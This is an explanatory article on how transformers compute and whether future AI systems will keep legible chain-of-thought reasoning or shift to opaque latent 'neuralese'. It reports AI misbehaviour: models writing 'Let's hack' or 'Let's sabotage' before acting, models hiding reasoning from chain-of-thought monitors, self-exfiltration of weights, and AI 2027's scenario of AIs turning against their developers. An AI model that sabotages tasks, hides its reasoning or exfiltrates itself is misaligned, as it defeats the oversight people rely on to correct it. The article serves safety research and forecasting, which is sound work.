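# Will advanced AI systems remain interpretable? Transformers and the prospect of opaque successors

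## How a transformer computes and what it means to read one

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to interpret because nobody writes their behaviour down in advance. Instead, developers train a neural network on an enormous body of text, and the training sets the network's billions of numerical parameters. Nearly all of the leading models use the same network design, the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*.

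Researchers can study how a transformer reaches an answer by analysing the numbers it computes internally and by reading the reasoning it writes out along the way. Much AI safety research assumes that both methods will still work on more capable systems. Whether they will depends partly on how those systems compute, and researchers have already built language models that compute differently from transformers. Some specialists think the transformer will last, some expect a more opaque design to replace it, and others think the design matters less than how developers train their models.

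### From one token to the next

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As an example, we follow "in", the last token of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", through the model.

The model first replaces the token with its embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) taken from a table learned during training. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever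 one layer adds stays available to later layers unless a layer in between erases it.

Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at "in" with the keys at "in" and at every earlier token, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Its result at position i is the weighted sum

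rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value vector at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. If a head puts nearly all of its weight on "Tower", then one more matrix multiplication adds a transformed copy of information from "Tower" to the stream at "in".

Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on one position at a time. Each expands the vector into a wider set of artificial neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a simple non-linear function, and projects the result back down. In the example, a feed-forward layer might supply the link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris, though finding out which component does which job in a real model requires experiments.

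GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, stacks 96 such pairs, each usually counted as one layer. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token, ideally "Paris". One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and the numbers it produces along the way are the model's activations. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with all its layers removed can predict the next token only from the current one, so it can follow "Barack" with "Obama" but do little else.

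### Why late results must return as text

To continue, the software appends "Paris" to the text and runs the model again. It does not need to recompute the earlier tokens, because in this design later tokens cannot change their activations. So it keeps their keys and values for each layer in what is called the key-value cache. When "Paris" reaches layer 40, the heads there compare its query with the layer-40 keys of all the earlier tokens and mix in their layer-40 values. A token can thus draw on a great deal of earlier computation that never appeared in the text.

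Cached activations carry information forwards through the text and upwards through the layers, but never back to an earlier layer. Suppose that in a 96-layer model an intermediate result first appears at the tenth token, in the output of layer 90. Layer 91 can use that result when processing any later token, but only six layers remain to build on it. The result can return to layer 1 only if the model outputs a token that expresses it. That token enters the next forward pass at the bottom, where all 96 layers can work on it.

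A model uses this route repeatedly when it writes out its working, which is called its chain of thought (CoT). Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down intermediate results in a hard maths problem. The route can carry only a little information at a time. One example model in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a single token can convey at most about 17 bits, while each vector inside the model holds 2,048 numbers.

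### Reading activations and reading written reasoning

People use "interpretable" for two different achievements, and the difference matters for almost every argument about future architectures.

One way to read a transformer is to study its activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by finding what its activations represent and how its parts compute with them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, although the model may not use it. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder represents a vector of activations as a few active features from a very large set. People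 can label many of these features.

Reading even a transformer is difficult. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many again. The stream therefore has to carry many overlapping signals, which they expect to make it unusually hard to interpret. They reverse-engineered only models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. Later tools work on full-size models but give only partial readings.

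The other achievement is reading the chain of thought. Nobody can directly check whether this text faithfully reflects what the model computed without already being able to interpret the computation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore follow earlier work in asking a more practical question, which is whether a monitor can use the text to detect that a model is doing something dangerous. This is an example of monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect specified properties of a model's behaviour. Monitorability always depends on the observer and the property.

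Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure two components of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the model's written reasoning, and coverage is whether that reasoning contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. They had a language model grade each from 0 to 4, using only hard problems that the tested model had solved, because a model may not need written reasoning to solve an easy one. Across five reasoning models, the average scores, as percentages of the maximum, ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 for legibility and from 95.3 to 99.4 for coverage. These scores are high, but the models date from 2025 and had no particular reason to conceal anything. The researchers present their method as a complement to adversarial tests.

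A system can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. For example, a model might work out (3 + 4) × 5 by passing vectors to itself instead of words. It writes nothing before the answer, so its coverage is zero and a monitor that reads text cannot follow its working. Yet a researcher who applies the logit lens to the first of those vectors might find that the top-ranked token is "7". For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such vectors should count as interpretable, but treat them as uninterpretable in their calculations. The reverse case, in which a monitor can follow a transformer's working but nobody can decode most of its activations, is closer to everyday practice.

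### Necessity and propensity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument for relying on written reasoning. The position paper, whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, gives two reasons to expect that a model's chain of thought will reveal misbehaviour.

Sophisticated planning needs working memory to store intermediate results and build on them. A transformer can return results from its late layers to its early ones only as tokens, so any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text at some point. The most severe harms that people worry about, such as a model copying its own parameters out of a company's servers unnoticed, probably require such long reasoning. If so, a model could not carry them out without writing some of the reasoning down.

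This establishes only that information passes through the text, not that people can understand it, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. To address this, Korbak and colleagues make the empirical claim that training on human writing leaves models with a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. The argument therefore depends on both a fact about the architecture and an observation about training, and the observation could much more easily stop being true. They also concede that incriminating steps could stay in the activations while the text contains only harmless ones, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

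Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on what it can do without writing anything, which researchers call its no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, measures this by making models answer maths problems immediately. It reports how long a human would take on problems that the model solves half the time, using human times estimated by Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. The limit can shift somewhat even in an ordinary transformer. Redwood Research found that Opus 4.5's score on relatively easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when irrelevant filler, such as a string of numbers, preceded the answer. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, although it cannot carry an intermediate result back to the first layer.

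The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, sometimes frankly. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. They regard this tendency as useful but less dependable than the first reason, because it can change with training or when a model detects that someone is reading.

A related measure is CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when instructed to. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that cannot change its reasoning on request may also be unable to change it to evade a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, describes a test suite of more than 13,000 tasks that pair benchmark problems with instructions about the reasoning,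 such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The most capable models of the time complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. In an example from the accompanying research paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome" and complied 5% of the time. Larger models did somewhat better, while longer reasoning and further training made control worse.

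OpenAI acknowledges that following a formatting instruction is only a rough proxy for hiding a plan. The scores are also out of date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its September model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less monitorable.

### How readable reasoning could be lost

Korbak and colleagues name four developments that could make chains of thought less monitorable. Three concern training:

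- Developers now train reasoning models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers whatever the route to them. With enough of it the text may drift away from legible English, as it did in some earlier experiments.
- Developers may train on the chain of thought itself, to make it shorter or to remove offensive content. A model could then learn to produce acceptable-looking text that reflects its decisions less well.
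- Pressure can also arrive indirectly. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to please people may alter the reasoning too. And if developers use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training environments, they may, over several generations of models, select for misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

The fourth is a change of architecture that lets models carry out long reasoning in their activations. This would threaten necessity, whereas the training pressures mostly threaten propensity and the ordinary meanings of words, and can do so in an unmodified transformer. Necessity may also weaken without a new architecture, since a more capable transformer might solve harder problems within a single forward pass.

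Much safety research assumes that future frontier systems will still have to pass long reasoning through text in which words keep roughly their ordinary meanings. It also assumes that these systems' activations will be similar enough to those of current transformers for today's tools, or their direct descendants, to extract useful information. Either assumption could turn out to be false even if the other is true.

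### The possible departures

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model carries out in its activations and does not write as text. Researchers informally call it "neuralese" when it takes the form of vectors that a model passes to itself or to other models. The designs that could produce it differ in how much step-by-step computation they allow between one readable point and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this quantity opaque serial depth.

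- Recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, runs some layers several times before producing a token, which deepens the computation without adding parameters. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, observe that 60 layers run twice come to about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, but that developers could raise the number of loops much further.
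- Recurrent networks pass an internal state from each token to the next, so a chain of computation can grow with the length of the text and never surface as words. State-space models such as Mamba belong to the same broad family and summarise all earlier text in a state of fixed size, where a transformer keeps separate cache entries for every token.
- In a latent chain of thought, the final vector of one forward pass becomes the input to the next, in place of a token's embedding. Shibo Hao and colleagues built a model of this kind, Coconut, in 2024, and it opens a direct path from the last layer back to the first.
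- Text diffusion models draft many tokens at once and refine the draft over several steps. People can read the intermediate drafts, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that these may not set out the reasoning as a chain of thought often does.
- Persistent latent memory stores activation vectors and makes them available to the model in later sessions. The model can retrieve a vector, compute with it and store the result, so unwritten reasoning can accumulate over many uses with no limit that follows from the size of the model.

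Most of these designs allow some written reasoning. A looped transformer still produces tokens and can still write a chain of thought, but the worry is that fewer problems will require it to. This worry became public in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that even if a model generates readable tokens alongside its latent state, a long path through the latent state remains.

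## The case that future systems will stay transformer-like and readable

If *The Information* is right about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed how its model computes but kept it a transformer that writes a chain of thought. Developers have likewise modified the transformer for several years without replacing it. The optimistic view is that they will keep doing so and that people will be able to read the resulting systems. No single source sets out this whole view, but different people have argued for each part of it.

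### Why the transformer is hard to displace

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post from the research group Aether, gives six arguments for expecting models to move to long chains of latent reasoning and seven against. One of the strongest against concerns training speed. Developers have the whole training text in advance, so a transformer can process all of its tokens at once, with each layer waiting only for the layer below. For a text of 8,000 tokens, a 100-layer model has to work through its 100 layers in order, and each layer consists mostly of the large matrix multiplications that AI chips do best. A classic recurrent network instead computes

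hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where hₜ is its internal state at token t, xₜ is the embedding of that token and f is a non-linear function. It cannot begin token 5,000 until it has finished token 4,999, so the same text takes 8,000 steps in order.

Making the computation for each token deeper also slows training. The Aether post observes that training runs rarely last more than six months, because companies want to use the latest hardware and methods. If a model has twice as many sequential operations, each batch of training text takes at least about twice as long, so the model gets through about half as many batches in the same time. Developers can enlarge the batches, but beyond a certain size this helps very little. A much deeper model would therefore have to learn more from each example to be worth training.

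The Chinese company MiniMax ran into other problems when it tried to move away from standard attention, often called full attention. Full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention avoids this by summarising the earlier text in a state of fixed size. MiniMax mixed the two kinds in an earlier model, and the mixture looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time. The company returned to full attention for its M2 model. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, reports in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the mixture had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning at larger scale.

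Sun also says that the supporting software lags far behind. Programs for linear attention often leave chips idle waiting for data from memory, and linear attention is more sensitive to rounding errors. MiniMax also tried converting a trained model. It replaced some of the model's full attention with a version that looks only at recent tokens, then trained the model further. Performance fell as texts grew longer. The team's explanation was that the heads that retrieve distant information form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. If that is generally true, a company cannot cheaply test a new design on a model it already has. Sun still thinks the software problems are solvable and expects the alternatives to become more attractive as texts get longer. MiniMax kept attention in its next model. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention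 mechanism* (2026) describes a successor that uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

Other developers have turned the alternatives into parts of a transformer. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 as models that use full attention in a minority of their layers and methods that use fewer computing resources in the rest. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that linear attention on its own is worse at retrieving information from earlier text, while hybrids of the two match or exceed full attention. Linear attention also keeps much of the transformer's training speed, because a computer can combine its updates in groups rather than one by one.

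It's debatable whether the transformer has absorbed these components or the other way round. One of the models in *Every Attention Matters* has seven linear layers for each layer of full attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers in such hybrids build the query that full attention uses to look something up. A researcher who could read only the full-attention layers would therefore not learn how the query was built. Written reasoning is less affected, because linear layers, like full attention, never send a result from a late layer back to an early one.

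### The pull of human text

A company that solved the engineering problems would still need data to train a latent reasoner. People have written down an enormous amount of step-by-step reasoning, but there is no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors. The Aether post credits James Chua with the argument that natural language is a strong local optimum for reasoning, meaning that small departures from it make a model worse even if a better method exists further away. Models also have to produce essays, emails and code, so a model whose concepts were far from human language would have to translate them. If its concepts were close to human language, it would gain less from leaving words out.

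In September 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten gave much the same reason why developers do not let a model loop until it has solved a problem. Transformers learn to reason in text partly from examples of people hesitating, trying an approach and correcting themselves, but nobody can currently train them to do the equivalent in unlimited loops.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the same training keeps words close to their ordinary meanings. Sheffield and colleagues call this the "natural language prior" and add that it holds only if developers do not optimise the text much for other purposes, a condition that reinforcement learning can break. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about chains of thought, cites OpenAI's o3, which learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter suspects that o3's language drifted because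 nothing rewarded it for writing as people do. The Aether post deliberately excludes such drift from its definition of neuralese, so its arguments support the weaker prediction that models will keep reasoning in tokens, not that people will be able to follow that reasoning.

### Why long latent chains are hard to train

In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, whatever it predicted earlier. This method, called teacher forcing, allows training on all positions at once. A latent chain of thought has no real text to substitute. Each step takes the vector from the previous step as input, so the model has to produce the vectors in order.

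It then has to work out how each vector affected the answer. Training adjusts a model using gradients, which measure how a small change at one point would alter the final error. For a chain of P vectors h₁ to h_P, the gradient at the first vector contains the product

(∂h_P/∂h_{P−1}) × … × (∂h₂/∂h₁)

with one factor for each step. As a simplified example, suppose that every factor is an ordinary number. If each is 0.9, a chain of 100 steps shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size, and the early steps learn almost nothing. If each is 1.1, the gradient grows about 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) cites experiments in which adding latent steps significantly harmed performance and destabilised training.

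Researchers have known about this problem for 30 years and have partial remedies. *Neuralese is actually probably good for alignment*, an online essay that favours latent reasoning, suggests rescaling the gradients at each stage. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a looped transformer in 2025 and sent gradients back through only the last few loops. According to the Aether post, no neuralese model yet worked at scale. GPT-6 Astra may be an exception, but the post was concerned with 10,000 or more sequential operations without readable text, compared with about 500 in one forward pass of a 2025 model. Astral Codex Ten quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would leave it far short of 10,000 operations.

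Better gradients would not provide guidance on what the model's intermediate vectors should contain. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that without such guidance, an untrained model tends to learn shortcuts from surface features of the question to the answer, and that further training on those shortcuts entrenches them. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly finds that rewarding only the final answer does not produce meaningful latent steps, while supervising the steps directly makes training much more stable.

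The argument from human text is weaker because written solutions can supervise latent reasoning, as they did for Coconut. Its training began with written reasoning and replaced it with vectors in stages. Switching to latent reasoning takes more work without a ready-made collection of examples, but developers may be able to convert the written reasoning they already have.

### Why written reasoning may be worth keeping

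Models began to write out long reasoning because it made them better at hard problems. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, an online essay from 2026, describes the resulting view into their thinking as almost accidental. If text helps a model think, developers have a reason other than safety to keep it.

One possible benefit of reasoning in tokens is error correction. A slightly wrong vector passes its error to the next step, where it can grow. Choosing a token discards small deviations, because the next step receives the same embedding however strongly the model favoured that token. The Aether post mentions this possibility and adds that if a latent reasoner had to learn similar bottlenecks to work well, developers would gain less by switching.

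A model can also reread its text. A commenter on the Aether post suggested that developers could use this in training. The model would find a mistake in its chain of thought, insert a correction and continue from there, then train on the revised version if it led to better results. The commenter expected many details of this proposal to be wrong. The post's author replied that latent reasoners might also learn to reflect on their activations, though probably less easily.

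Text is also easy to share between models, because any language model can read English but would need training to interpret vectors from a model with different parameters. *What is neuralese?*, an online explainer, notes that this lets developers use weaker, more trusted models to check a stronger one. The Aether post adds that visible reasoning has commercial uses, since it helps customers see why a model ignored an instruction and helps companies build detectors for misuse. But the post also expresses doubt that companies would keep readable reasoning for long if latent reasoning became much more capable. These advantages could persuade companies to keep using text if the two were about equally capable, but probably not if the gap were large.

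### Whether other designs would be harder to understand

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, answers the common complaint that neural networks are unreadable because they consist of huge tables of numbers. It first argues that general intelligence probably requires a great many simple connected units, since brains have this form and neural networks quickly overtook systems that engineers had spent decades designing by hand.

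The essay then compares transformers with other ways of building such a system. Artificial neurons that fire in irregular bursts, as biological ones do, would be much harder to follow than layers that compute in a fixed order. If the connections were physical parts of an analogue device, even measuring their strength could be a major task. A transformer's parameters and activations are digital, so researchers can copy, inspect and change them exactly. By this comparison, the transformer belongs to the most interpretable family of designs known to be capable of general intelligence.

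The essay attributes most of the remaining difficulty to what the models learn. A system that predicts all kinds of human writing needs representations of nearly everything people write about, and those representations will be complicated whatever the system's design. The essay predicts "with high confidence" that any model that matches transformers at predicting text will also be very hard to interpret at first.

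One reader objected that a complex model of the world need not make the whole system opaque. Engineers could build separate parts for the system's knowledge, its goals and the policy by which it chooses actions, so that people could inspect the goals and the policy even if the knowledge remained obscure. A transformer mixes all three together. This reasonably challenges the claim that nothing better is possible, but a practical alternative would have to work and compete with transformers, and the reader did not offer such a system.

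A bigger gap is that the essay compares transformers with imitation brains and analogue devices, but does not rank them against looped transformers, state-space models or latent chains of thought, which are also digital systems built from matrix operations. The essay concedes that the lack of easier alternatives "could be very bad news", since it does not make transformers easier to read.

### Whether interpretability can mature in time

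Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about reading activations. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he says he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will amount to an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He notes that Anthropic has found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and has traced how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In a separate exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

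Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. He says that AI as a whole is further ahead than the effort to interpret it, and calls the situation a race. His estimate of five to ten years from 2025 means 2030 to 2035, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. To gain time, Amodei wants more researchers in the field, rules that require companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. The export controls might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and they could use part of it to work on interpretability.

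Amodei's history of the field suggests that another change in the kind of model being studied could delay interpretability research. Early researchers found individual neurons in image models that responded to cars or wheels. When his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they found some neurons like these, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Progress stalled until sparse autoencoders offered a way to separate them. The field recovered from the move to language, but his timetable leaves little room for another such delay.

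### What would have to be true

Future systems will be readable in both senses only if long reasoning still passes through ordinary words and tools for reading activations become reliable before the systems that most need them arrive.

The weakest premise is that a system will stay readable if it stays a transformer. A looped transformer can still process a whole training text in parallel, because all the tokens go through the first loop together, then the second, and so on. It also learns from the same human writing as a standard transformer and can use much of the same software. The arguments about training speed and human text are therefore strong against long latent chains of thought, but much weaker against moderate looping. Looping is limited mainly by the computation it requires, since the model could use the computation for each extra loop to write more tokens instead.

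Forecasters have been much more confident that transformers will remain state-of-the-art than that advanced AI will primarily use text. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a question about 1 January 2027, stood at 98% in November 2025, though only 19 people had answered it. The Aether post cites a prediction market by the researcher Fabien Roger on whether early transformative AIs will primarily use text, which stood at 47%. The two questions cover different periods, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But Roger's market uses a loose definition of primarily using text, which allows up to 100,000 major sequential operations between one readable point and the next, about 200 times as many as a 2025 model performed in a forward pass.

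## The case that an opaque successor is coming

People who expect an opaque successor can accept that long latent chains of thought are hard to train. They argue that reasoning in text limits models enough for developers to keep trying to train them to reason in latent space, and that recent changes in training have made the difficulties matter less.

### How much information a token carries

A choice among N options conveys at most log₂ N bits. If a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token it writes therefore conveys at most

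log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits

A residual stream with 8,192 dimensions, stored at 16 bits per number, occupies 131,072 bits, about 7,400 times as many as a token. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, makes the same comparison with slightly different numbers and estimates that a model that fed its vectors back to its early layers could transmit over 1,000 times more information than it could through tokens.

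Both figures are upper limits. A token would convey 17.6 bits only if all 200,000 options were equally likely, and most words are far more predictable than that. The figure for the vector measures storage, not information that the model can use. Changing the last few bits of each number would hardly affect the output, and different parts of the vector may duplicate one another. But even if the model could use only one bit in a hundred, the vector would still carry about 74 times the token's 17.6 bits.

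The discarded information might also be worthless. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* considers the possibility that tokens preserve just the distinctions between vectors that matter. Starting each pass from a clean embedding might even help, because the early layers could then specialise in syntax and simple features. Following the researcher Eric Drexler, the post still considers it unlikely that tokens for "mouth noises" would be the best language for a machine that can use rich vectors.

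A more serious reply is that a transformer does not depend on tokens alone to remember its earlier work. *AI 2027* compares current models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing everything down, but it acknowledges in its technical explanation that a transformer can also use its cached activations for earlier tokens. Only information passing from late layers back to early ones is limited to 17.6 bits per token.

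The bandwidth argument therefore applies mainly to problems that need many steps in sequence and have intermediate results that are hard to put into words. When a model works out (3 + 4) × 5, the intermediate result "7" fits into one token without losing anything useful. A half-formed judgement about a chess position might take several paragraphs to express, and a model that could send the vector back to its first layer would not have to write them.

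### What latent reasoning might save

Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column from September 2026, reports that researchers have been exploring a trade-off in which a model reveals less of its working but performs better and costs less to use. It compares recurrent depth to redesigning a factory so that a product passes repeatedly through a few workstations instead of once through many.

Reusing layers could make a model smaller. If a developer runs 30 layers four times instead of building 120 separate layers, the model has the same depth but stores only about a quarter of the parameters, so it needs less memory. The amount of computation stays the same, because each token still goes through 120 layer passes.

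The smaller model also has less room for knowledge. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares looping to giving a mathematician more time, and adding real layers to hiring a better mathematician. He asked Fable, an Anthropic model, to estimate the gains in units of a model generation, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Its estimates were about 0.03 of a generation for doubling the layers by looping and about 0.25 for doubling the real layers. These are guesses, not measurements, but they suggest why a developer might add loops to a large model instead of replacing it with a small looped one.

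The other possible saving is in tokens. Customers pay for written reasoning and wait while the model produces it. If looping makes each token k times as expensive and reduces the number of tokens from T to T′, the total cost falls only if

kT′ < T

With k = 2, a model that used to write 10,000 tokens must now write fewer than 5,000. A similar constraint applies to a latent chain of thought, because each vector requires its own forward pass. Replacing 1,000 tokens with 1,000 vectors would save almost nothing, so the developer saves money only if one vector can replace several tokens. The bandwidth argument makes this plausible but does not establish it.

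### Why one company's choice could spread

A company that prefers readable reasoning might still give it up if a rival gained an advantage by doing so. Mint accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of having "fired the starting gun" with GPT-6 Astra on a more dangerous race. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish summary of reporting by TechCrunch, says Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed recurrent depth. It quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, as saying laws may be needed to prevent a "race to the bottom".

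Techniques also spread quickly between companies. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in reply to the AI 2027 scenario, presents its author's view rather than MIRI's. The author expects the leading companies to stay close together because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and because companies and governments spy. If so, the first company to make latent reasoning work might soon lose its advantage, which reduces the incentive to be first. But competitors could soon use the technique too, so one company's restraint would not keep reasoning readable across the industry.

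This argument depends on how large the advantage is. Companies do not need to copy a technique that saves a few per cent and makes their models harder to debug. If latent reasoning let a model do valuable work that text-based models could not, companies would find it much harder to avoid using it, so voluntary promises not to use it would be hardest to keep just when the technique became powerful.

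### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards correct answers whether or not the reasoning behind them is readable. An ordinary transformer's reasoning still passes through words it learned from people, but a latent reasoner's intermediate vectors have no established human meanings to begin with. Unless developers supervised those vectors in some other way, training would shape them only by whether they helped produce the right answer.

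The growth of reinforcement learning also weakens the transformer's advantage in training speed, which depends on having the whole text in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own attempts one token at a time, so recurrence adds less delay.

How much this matters depends on how companies divide their training budgets. The Aether post reports that until recently companies spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on later training. xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two had become about equal for that model. Suppose, for illustration, that recurrence makes pretraining ten times as expensive and leaves the cost of later training unchanged. The total cost would then rise by a factor of about 9.9 at the 100-to-1 ratio and 5.5 with equal spending. A developer could avoid most of the extra cost by pretraining an ordinary transformer and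 adding recurrence afterwards.

Recurrence would still complicate later training, though. After the model finishes an attempt, the developer has to calculate how to adjust its parameters. A transformer can do this for all the tokens in the attempt at once, while a recurrent model has to work backward one step at a time, and its gradients can shrink or grow along the way. Reinforcement learning reduces the relative disadvantage of recurrence but does not solve this problem.

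The Aether post also argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, is likely to favour building a good step-by-step method inside the network over learning to output tokens that serve as the steps. The reason it gives is that the parameters allow many more ways of combining steps. This seems less convincing than the argument about cost, because reinforcement learning can also reward tokens that lead to fruitful reasoning later. Having to choose a definite token may even help with strict logic, which is awkward to represent in continuous vectors.

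### Thinking without words

Some people say they do their best work without thinking in words, and others report having no inner monologue. The Aether post treats these reports as weak evidence that language is not the main medium of human thought. It also cites a 2015 study by Langland-Hassan and colleagues, which found no correlation between impaired inner speech and problems with attention or executive function. The study had only 11 patients, and its one test of inner speech was silent rhyming. Even if people can think without words, their brains evolved to do it, and that is little evidence of what developers can train a language model to do.

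The post's most general argument is that a model with unrestricted latent reasoning could do everything a text-based model can do. It could still write down its reasoning when that helped, and use long chains of vectors when they were more efficient. This is true in principle, but a developer has to choose between models it can train on a limited budget, and the more flexible design may perform worse within that budget.

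### The forecast in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems increasingly take over its research. In March 2027, thousands of copies of its model Agent-2 help make two breakthroughs, "neuralese recurrence and memory" and a better way of training a model to do quickly what previously took it a lot of time and computation.

In the scenario, the recurrence is a latent chain of thought, and the memory replaces written notes with bundles of vectors. Some memory banks last for a single task, while others are shared by all the agents that work for a person or company, or that do a type of job. Researchers can no longer simply read the model's reasoning, so they have to ask the model to translate it or use interpretability tools that only partly work.

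OpenBrain builds both breakthroughs into Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Other parts of research remain slow, so its algorithmic progress becomes only about four times as fast. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the AIs also communicate by sending vectors to one another in the branch of the story where they turn against their developers.

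The scenario's technical notes are more cautious than the story. The authors write that, to their knowledge, no leading company had used neuralese in a frontier model by April 2025, probably because the gains were too small to justify slower training. They forecast that this tradeoff would look much better by April 2027 because of improved techniques and a larger share of training after pretraining. They also describe other routes to roughly the same outcome. Models might learn an artificial language that people cannot follow, or developers might train written reasoning to look harmless until it no longer revealed bad intentions. The authors say their story would be more optimistic, and different in important ways, if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English.

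The MIRI author agreed that neuralese would be dangerous but was less sure that it would arrive on time. Training it at all efficiently would require an algorithmic breakthrough, which the author called "a point of major uncertainty" while expecting the story's other breakthrough to "just happen". The online essay *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that language models will still use text-based chains of thought, not neuralese. It also predicts that their progress will generally slow, which would leave less need for the kind of breakthrough *AI 2027* describes.

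Alexander recalls that other critics objected to the idea itself, and that some accused the scenario of misleading readers with a hypothetical technology. He brought this up in September 2026, after the news about GPT-6 Astra, though he says unlimited looping is still out of reach. The scenario's date is in spring 2027, so neither side has been proved right yet.

### Other forecasts and how they have fared

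Forecasting sites offer more precise predictions, though few people made them. In August 2025, the 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) gave a median date of 19 June 2027. They put a 25% chance on a release before 18 September 2026 and about a 10% chance on none before 2030. By November, 49 people had taken part and Metaculus showed a later estimate of 1 December 2027.

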